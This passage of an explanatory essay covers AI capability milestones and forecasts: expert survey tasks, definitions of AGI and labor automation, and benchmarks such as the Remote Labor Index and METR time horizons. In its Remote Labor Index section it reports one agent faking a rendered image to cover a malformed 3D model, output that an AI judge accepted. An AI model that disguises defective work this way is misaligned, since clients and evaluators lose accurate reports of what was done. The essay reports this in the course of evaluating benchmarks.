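The system must do each task without further human input, and four of the seven start from a one-sentence description. People now give work to agents in much the same way, although agents could do little of it in 2023. The new tasks are also closer to paid work than Angry Birds is, but they too have started to become dated. The fine-tuning task depends on language models remaining worth fine-tuning. The replication task refers to the standards of a challenge on the website Papers with Code, which closed in 2025.

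### Why the dates receded

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 of the old tasks with the 2016 results. Respondents now expected 15 of them later than respondents had in 2016, and 3 earlier, even though AI had improved enormously since then. Taken at face value, this would mean researchers were disappointed with progress.

Four of the 18 dates were bound to move later. In 2016, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of success by 2019 for Angry Birds, by 2020 for poker, and by 2022 for laundry and StarCraft. Someone asked in 2023 "how many years until" a task is achieved can't give a date in the past, even if AI achieved it on schedule. (This assumes that the 18 tasks are the ones in the main chart of the 2016 paper, which they probably are.) Of the other 14 dates, at least 11 moved later. If each were equally likely to move either way, at least 11 of the 14 would move later about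 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Some respondents may not have known what AI could already do. A commenter on Levermore's post called the 2022 answers "total garbage" because they put several tasks about five years away, including at least one that AI had clearly achieved before the survey. Levermore agreed that the experts seemed poorly informed about progress across the field. Averaging the curves adds to the problem, because the combined date will be in the future if fewer than half of the respondents think AI has already achieved a task, however sure the others are. Respondents may also have read the tasks strictly and thought that a system with occasional bad failures did not yet perform "as well as" a person.

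The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 combined the answers in the same way, so a change of method is not the reason. The method does matter for comparisons with 2019. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with a different method, the date for a bestselling novel moved from 2049 to 2059. A different mix of people isn't a convincing explanation either, because the 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences as the first, and the people from the four sources added in 2023 held similar opinions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that charts show the range of the middle half of the individual answers, so that readers can see how much the experts disagree.

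The forecasts moved partly because the leading labs largely lost interest in games between 2016 and 2022, so the people who answered in 2022 had seen little recent progress on those tasks. The change from 2022 to 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, fits this explanation. Respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 old tasks and later dates for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The change was statistically significant for seven tasks, all of which got earlier dates. None of the seven is a game. Six involve language, speech or video, and the other is a race between a robot and human runners.

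The number of tasks whose forecast dates have moved earlier or later is therefore a poor measure of progress, because it depends on how many of the tasks belong to a line of research that labs have abandoned. The researchers who wrote the 2016 list could not have known which line that would be.

### Eight tasks in December 2026

Some of the 2016 respondents estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The table compares their median estimates for seven of those tasks with what AI has done, and adds the unsolved mathematics problem from 2023. The third column gives the year in which the combined 2016 forecast reached 50%.

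| Task | Chance by 2026, as forecast in 2016 | Even chance by | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 5% | 2059 | Met, except perhaps for one clause |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | 2050 | Met |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | Not asked | Not asked | Met |
| Write a novel good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 1% | 2049 | Unclear |
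| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 90% | 2019 | No known success |
| Beat the best Go players after as few games as they have played | 10% | 2034 | No known success |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 55% | 2022 | Unclear, because of the speed |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 30% | 2028 | Met in substance |

**Publishable theorems.** In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Earlier that month OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture,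 which implies that for many optimization problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The task requires AI to prove such theorems "routinely". *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

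The task also asks the system to come up with the theorems itself, and people had stated these conjectures long before. A strict judge could therefore call the task unmet. But the model had to think of the many intermediate results in a long proof, and few people who worried about AI doing mathematical research would be reassured that the conjectures came from people. If the milestone stayed unmet for this reason alone, it would be a miss.

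**The Putnam competition** is a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year. A month later a system from the start-up Axiom solved all twelve problems of the new contest, although it took more time than human entrants get. Since then AI has solved much harder problems.

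**A long-unsolved problem.** Solving the conjectures above would satisfy this task, as long as nobody helped the model after giving it the problem. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize problems, one of which, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

One task is to write a novel "good enough" to reach the bestseller list, but the list ranks books by sales, which also depend on the author's fame, the publisher's marketing and whether people want to buy a novel by a machine. There is no well-known case of an openly AI-written novel on the list, though a human author may already have reached it with a mostly AI-written book without saying so. A blind comparison by readers or editors would be a better test of quality.

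The respondents were most confident about the Angry Birds task, which probably remains unmet for the reason Levermore gave. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent might manage it with enough effort, but success would bring a lab very little attention.

**Go from few games.** The strongest Go programs still learn from far more games than a person could play. AlphaGo Zero, which learned in 2017 without any human game records, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about a hundred times Lee Sedol's estimated total. The task also doesn't specify whether reading about a game counts as training on it, so a pretrained model could stay within the limit despite having read thousands of commentaries and game records.

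**Laundry.** Robots from several companies can fold clothes, and in 2024 one from the start-up Physical Intelligence was folding them straight out of a dryer. But the milestone requires robots to fold "as fast" as store employees. Demonstrations have tended to be slow, and it would take a timed contest to determine whether robots meet that requirement.

**The 5 km race.** In April 2026 a robot built by the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, over six minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under twelve minutes, compared with the human road record of 12:49. The survey's definition works well here because we can tell the task is feasible without staging a 5 km race. This milestone came slightly earlier than the combined forecast, but it shows less than one might have hoped, because a robot with legs built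 for running is as narrow as Deep Blue and may be no use for wiring a house.

### Theorems before bestsellers

The survey forecasts also implied an order in which AI would acquire different abilities. In 2016 the combined forecasts put the bestselling novel about ten years before publishable theorems. By 2023 the gap had grown to about 20 years. Respondents in 2023 expected the novel roughly six years sooner than respondents in 2022 had, but their forecasts for theorems had hardly changed.

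This was a reasonable guess about the AI systems of 2023. ChatGPT wrote fluent stories but made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Its training text included many novels but few records of how mathematicians find a proof. Anyone who expected pretraining to keep improving would have expected AI to reach the novel milestone first.

The order became wrong with reasoning models, which learn from problems with checkable answers. A program such as Lean can check proofs automatically as often as developers like, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a novel is good. Mathematics thus went from one of the hardest subjects for AI to one of the easiest to train on, although the problems had not changed.

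This explanation can't apply to the 2016 forecasts, because there were no fluent chatbots then. Respondents may have assumed that the tasks hardest for people would come last for machines. Symbolic programs such as the Logic Theorist had shown that this assumption is unreliable.

AI may already be able to write a bestseller, with only the evidence missing. If so, the respondents were wrong about the date for theorems but not necessarily about which milestone would come first. Either way, a university that had waited for AI to write bestsellers before preparing for it to do mathematics would have had no warning.

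The theorems were also weaker evidence about other abilities than many people would have expected. There was no clear demonstration that year of a robot that folds shirts as fast as a store employee, even though a machine that can prove the local smoothing conjecture might seem close to doing all human work. The respondents may not have believed in a strong connection, since Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between people's forecasts for the tasks and for human-level AI. But with an average of only 36.5 forecasts per task, they could easily have missed a modest correlation.

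### Whether to keep the old tasks

The main reason to keep old tasks in a survey is to make its results comparable with those of earlier surveys. If the 2023 survey had dropped or reworded them, nobody could have seen that ChatGPT changed expectations about language much more than expectations about games. Tasks that AI can already do also help check how well informed the respondents are. If many experts think that AI is still years away from winning at poker, readers should trust their other answers less.

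A judge can score the original forecasts using only the old wording, so the need to score them is a weaker reason to keep old tasks on the list. Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts without asking anyone for new forecasts.

Keeping old tasks does more harm in a small survey. In 2023 each of the 39 tasks received around 250 estimates, and dropping ten old ones would have raised this to about 340, a small gain. In 2016 some tasks had only 24 answers, and in a survey of that size every stale task takes answers away from a better one. Old tasks can also mislead readers, who will see headlines about how many forecasts have moved later without knowing that AI finished some of those tasks long ago.

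Survey writers can avoid most of this by first asking whether AI has already done the task and, if so, which system did it. Respondents who answer yes then don't have to give a future date for a finished task, and the others can still make a forecast. Zhang and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2019 and left out poker, because a program had beaten top players that July. That keeps finished tasks out of the forecasts, but it relies on survey writers to judge correctly which tasks are finished, and the disagreement over Atari shows that careful people can reach opposite conclusions.

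It is best to introduce new tasks while the survey still includes the old ones, as in 2023, so that at least one group of respondents answers both. If a later survey drops Angry Birds, researchers can then compare forecasts for the replacement with forecasts for the original. Surveys should also report results separately for each kind of task. In 2023, an average over games, robots, prose and mathematics would have looked fairly accurate even though the forecasts for games were too early and those for text too late.

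## Defining a milestone by the work AI could do

The surveys that asked about Angry Birds and publishable theorems also asked when machines would be able to do all human work. This question looks much less vulnerable to a change of paradigm than a list of tasks, because it names an outcome without specifying whether symbolic programs, game-playing agents or language models bring it about. It also seems to need no linking assumption, since people who want to know when AI will be able to do most jobs can use that ability itself as the milestone.

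### From the employment test to high-level machine intelligence

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a milestone of this kind in 2005, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. He took 22 examples from an American job database, including paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counselor. He anticipated the objection from colleagues that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too.

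Leaving out the method made sense because it was unclear which methods would work. In the 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson listed 22 techniques that AI researchers had developed and said we would have to wait and see which approaches worked. The list included neural networks and reinforcement learning, along with genetic algorithms and many others that have mattered far less since.

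Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, but later asked only whether we have the capability to automate them. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, gives part of the reason for this change: many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI leaned toward the employment test as its working definition of AGI and suggested running it as a series of vocational exams, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's license.

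The method matters again when a milestone relies on exams. Nobody can directly observe that a machine *could* do a job, so somebody has to choose a test, which needs its own linking assumption. Training on old exam papers could make a paralegal's exam as uninformative as the invented ministry's accountancy exam.

A thousand narrow programs, one for each job, would pass the employment test just as well as general-purpose systems that can learn any job. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage in which Nilsson argues for the general-purpose systems instead of special-purpose ones.

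OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because machines have to outperform people, not just do acceptable work, but looser because "most" work is enough. The charter does not specify whether "most" is measured by number of tasks, hours worked or wages earned, and the milestone could be reached years earlier by one measure than by another.

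High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone used in the surveys of AI researchers, is stricter than either because it requires unaided machines to be better and cheaper than people at *every* task. Respondents are supposed to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

### Two dates for nearly the same event

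Other respondents to the same surveys forecast when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, the point at which unaided machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later. The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reported by Grace and colleagues reached 50% probability.

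| Survey | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap but suggest several explanations. If the two descriptions refer to the same event, the gap is a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable.

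The most promising of these explanations seems to be that respondents were asked to name an occupation that would be automated late. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably base their date for *all* jobs on that one, while someone who reads "every task" may picture ordinary tasks. The assumption about science probably couldn't explain a 69-year gap unless many respondents expected a catastrophe.

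Respondents may also have considered whether AI would be adopted, not just whether it could do the work, because it is hard to imagine an occupation disappearing without thinking of employers, unions and laws. Even specialists such as Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording excludes deployment.

One result suggests that the FAOL dates are the outliers. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At those rates, the median time to human level was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The comparison is rough because it ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time.

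A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. As with the narrow tasks, half of the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. The first group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. For comparison, the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT changed many people's minds about AI.

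Leaving out the method kept these questions from becoming outdated between 2016 and 2023. But a planner who relied on the HLMI date would prepare for a different generation than one who relied on the FAOL date. Changes in the answers between surveys that use the same wording are more informative than any single date. Survey writers who need a date can ask different people each version of the question, as Grace and colleagues did, and publish both answers.

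### A definition from 2026, clause by clause

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

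- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, with 2025 performance as the baseline, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The percentile determines which people the machine has to outperform. "Human-level" could refer to a typical person or to the best one, and AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would in practice be far better at many of them. A high percentile prevents a false alarm when a system produces fluent but mediocre work. It also makes a miss more likely, because employers could replace many people with AI that is no better than the median professional.

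Fixing the baseline at 2025 keeps the human standard from rising as professionals adopt AI. Under an undated definition such as HLMI, a machine in 2035 would have to beat workers who use the tools of 2035. But comparing a later machine with the 2025 baseline requires samples of professional work saved from that year. The clause also doesn't specify whether 2025 performance includes help from the chatbots many professionals were already using.

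Because the milestone is restricted to non-physical work, its date doesn't depend on progress in robotics, as the date of the stricter Metaculus question may because of its model Ferrari assembly task. But at least eight of Nilsson's 22 jobs, including dishwasher and roofer's helper, are mainly physical, so a labor ministry would need a second milestone for those.

Requiring "every" occupation rules out a system that is superb at programming and poor at everything else, but it also means that a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the milestone. The 90% clause helps only within an occupation, where it stops a few odd tasks from causing a delay. Such tasks can change the expected date a lot. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about all the tasks that humans are "currently paid to do". The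 median respondent expected an even chance of AI being able to do 90% of them in 25 years, and 99% of them in 50 years.

A 10% allowance is also risky, because the definition does not say how to count tasks. Suppose a lawyer's job consists of twenty tasks, and AI outperforms lawyers at all of them except advising anxious clients and negotiating with the other side. AI would meet the 90% requirement even if those two tasks took up half of a lawyer's week and every firm still needed its lawyers. Weighting tasks by the hours people spent on them in 2025 would fix this.

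The cost limit prevents a developer from meeting the milestone with a demonstration too expensive for any customer to pay for. The limit is five times a worker's wage, which few employers would pay for a machine, so AI could meet this condition some time before it became worth using. That suits a milestone meant as a warning, provided that prices are falling. The limit covers only inference, the cost of running the model, and not the time people spend checking its output.

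Finally, outsiders can test a system that is commercially available. But a developer that kept its best system for internal use could automate much of its own research without meeting the milestone.

Summaries can lose a definition's careful wording. A footnote in the institute's own post describes the milestone as AI outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This changes the 90th percentile to the top and omits the cost limit, the baseline and the requirement to cover every occupation.

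Experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047, both assuming that the milestone is met before 2100. The question counts it as met when most of the panel agrees that such a system exists. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that this happens before 2100. For the experts, this implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. Their conditional forecast reached 75% in 2065, so the unconditional chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

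That is later than the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, although HLMI also covers physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be *cheaper* than people. The panel has different members, and its milestone sets a higher bar in some ways, such as the 90th percentile. Even so, one would expect a milestone with so many concessions to come first, especially after more than two years of fast progress. Stating the terms precisely evidently does not make forecasts from different surveys agree.

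### Measuring paid work

A definition by work eventually needs a test. The closest thing to an employment test so far is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work the freelancer delivered. A typical project might be a 3D model of a ring or an animated advertisement. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and about $633.

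An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three trained evaluators compare that version with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects in which most of the evaluators say yes. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so developers cannot train on them.

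When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, as of July 2026, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 automated 8.3% and GPT-5.5 automated 6.3%. Developers have released stronger models since then.

Some of the increase may come from changes to the harness. The July agents could work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized each draft. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had only one hour and lacked much of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software, so better models probably account for most of the later gains.

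Cost is not the main obstacle. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If every attempt used the full budget, each accepted project would cost about $950, including the failed attempts. That is one and a half times the average price of a project and nearly five times the median, so even this pessimistic figure is within the panel's limit. It excludes the cost of identifying the failed projects, which could be substantial.

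The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to reduce its reliance on human evaluators. It tuned the judge to agree with people on four earlier agents, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice what the human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and the 3D model that should have produced the picture was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the defect. The AI judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, but if it had been used to decide whether agents had reached a 15% milestone, it would have wrongly counted both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as reaching it.

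*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another measure from the same period, gives a very different impression. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. According to Brand and Burnham, the best model in February 2026 did at least as well as the professional in 74% of comparisons. The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was 4%.

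Both tests measure "economically valuable work", but a milestone of matching professionals on half of such work would have been met on GDPval and very far off on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks mostly require research and writing, which suit models trained on text. The Remote Labor Index favors projects whose results people can inspect by eye or ear, such as videos and 3D models, which current models are worse at producing. The results differ because of the current AI paradigm, even though neither test is defined in terms of it.

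Newer tests fall in between. Gemini 4 Carbon has the top pass rate, 45.9%, on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers professional work in 55 sub-industries. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organization's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average.

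None of these scores measures the fraction of jobs AI could do. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves dealing with clients, and GDPval supplies everything the worker needs in a single prompt. Brand and Burnham therefore think even near-perfect scores would not show that AI could take over whole jobs. They expect people in these professions to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results, as programmers already do.

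### How the work changes

If Brand and Burnham are right, the jobs in a milestone will change before AI can do them. Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, expects AI to transform work before it replaces anybody, by creating new occupations and tasks that people share with machines. There are signs of this on Upwork, the source of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that clients want AI used in a wider range of projects and combine tasks in new ways. AI-related projects also have larger budgets and involve more hours.

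A milestone writer has to decide whether to update the list of tasks as paid work changes. Suppose people do 100 tasks for pay and AI learns to do 60 of them. Employers stop paying people for those 60 and start paying them for 60 new tasks, 10 of which AI can do. AI can then do 60% of the tasks on the original list but only 10% of those on the updated list, although it has not lost any ability. If the list keeps changing this way, AI might never reach a milestone of 90%, because tasks leave the list soon after AI learns to do them.

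A frozen list is better for measuring what AI can do, and it makes scores from different years comparable. But AI could do every task on a list from 2025 while people worked in occupations that did not exist then. Someone worried about unemployment needs the updated list or, better, direct data on employment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' phrase "currently paid to do" is a simple way to freeze a list, as long as anyone reporting the result also gives the date of the survey.

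The word "unaided" in the definition of HLMI has become harder to apply. In 2016 it distinguished a machine that works alone from one with a human operator. Agents now use search engines, design software that people wrote and sometimes a second model as a critic. In the Remote Labor Index, people also prepared every brief and discarded projects with missing information. A strict reader could call all of this aid, while a lenient one might accept even an agent that asks its client a question every hour, as human freelancers often do. The definition would be clearer if it specified what people may do after they hand over the task, such as answering questions about their preferences but not correcting the work.

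AI may also be able to do a job for years before anyone uses it that way. Hong and colleagues observe that the economic impact of AI seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They attribute this partly to benchmarks favoring tasks that are easy to grade. Employers also need time to reorganize. If a milestone is defined by what is feasible, these delays don't affect its date. However, the milestone may then be met long before workers notice any change, and critics will call it a false alarm even if the capability is real.

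Adoption can also come before feasibility. A company may replace its support staff with a chatbot that does the job worse, because the savings outweigh the complaints. Both HLMI and FAOL require that machines can do the work "better" than people, so the staff would lose their jobs before machines met that requirement.

People could still have work even if machines did everything better. The Foresight Institute cites the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which a more productive party still gains by trading with a less productive one, as long as their relative strengths differ. But this would not guarantee people a wage they could live on. The institute quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who describes a future in which machines do almost all jobs for less than it costs to keep a human alive. A milestone for whether people can still earn a living would have to include wages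 as well as what machines can do.

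## Replacing a threshold with a scale, and fixing what counts as the system

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. Anyone tracking only whether AI could automate half the projects would have missed the increase, because that milestone was unmet on both dates. Once AI meets such a milestone, people learn nothing more from it. A score that people keep measuring shows changes both below and above any threshold. Forecasters can also pick a value slightly above the current one, which gives them the near-term questions Dafoe wanted even if the concern itself is remote.

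Most scores have a maximum, though, because nobody can get more than 100% on a test. Two measures are designed to avoid this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, a scale with no maximum because tasks can always be longer. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, so that harder benchmarks can still measure progress when easier ones are saturated.

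### How METR turns human working time into a scale

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software. Some take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Others take eight hours, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

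Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

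p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%, so p is 50% when t equals h.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so if each doubling of a task's length halves the odds, an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so people could expect even 80% success only on tasks of up to about 18 to 28 minutes.

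GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From then until early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, and the 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate. Neither the scale nor the trend depends on how developers build the models, which is much of the appeal.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it's often misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't even on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of someone new to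 the project. When METR tried issues from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did.

Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

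The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks in METR's later set, there was no usable measurement, so the time was an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. A forecaster can tolerate an error of that size, because if the horizon doubles every four months, it shifts the date of a milestone by about five months. But a judge deciding whether a particular model has passed a horizon of eight hours could easily get it wrong.

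### How the horizon outran its forecasters

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon of any model, at about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early March, and Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

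The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the one with the 2026 definition of AGI, had even less time to enjoy its forecast. When its survey opened on April 20, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Most of the progress that experts had expected in eight months had appeared in 18 days. (Some of the suddenness came from METR's timetable, because Anthropic had announced the model in April.)

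The panel's numbers look like a simple extrapolation of the old trend. A horizon of 1.5 hours on April 20 that doubles every 207 days reaches 3.5 hours on December 31. But horizons had been growing faster since reasoning models arrived, and doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in early 2025 that o3 lay above the long-run trend. Even if a scale stays meaningful after a change of paradigm, the rate of progress on it can change, so forecasters should check whether their trend line mixes two methods of building AI.

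Other forecasts from the period were also too low. The panel's median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems and earlier models had together already solved three. *Think Fast*, a study of how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes for a model released in September 2026.

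The panel's median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. AI may already have reached that horizon. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the usual ratio between the two horizons would put the 80% horizon at about 7 to 10 hours.

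### Running out of long tasks

To measure a horizon, testers need tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's collection, so few tasks remained that could show where its abilities stopped. METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

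In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR already described the larger collection as nearly saturated. With few informative tasks left, results also depend more on the analysis. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake it had made lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

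The scale can be extended, as its supporters say, but doing so is expensive. If four professionals each attempt a task that takes a work week, METR has to pay for about 160 hours of work to measure how long one task takes people, and some of the professionals will fail. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, which estimates a task's difficulty from AI models' results and then converts that into human time. The conversion has to hold for tasks longer than any that people have timed, and the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found is a reason for caution.

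On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version of the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people much longer. Models did worse where the work required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As with novels, developers have no quick way to check a choice of research direction, so they can't easily train models to choose well.

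### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index needs no human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Suppose that models A and B have taken an easy test, and B and C a hard one. Nobody has compared A with C directly, but B's results connect them. The researchers did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores and leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They looked for the numbers that best fit the equation

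score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

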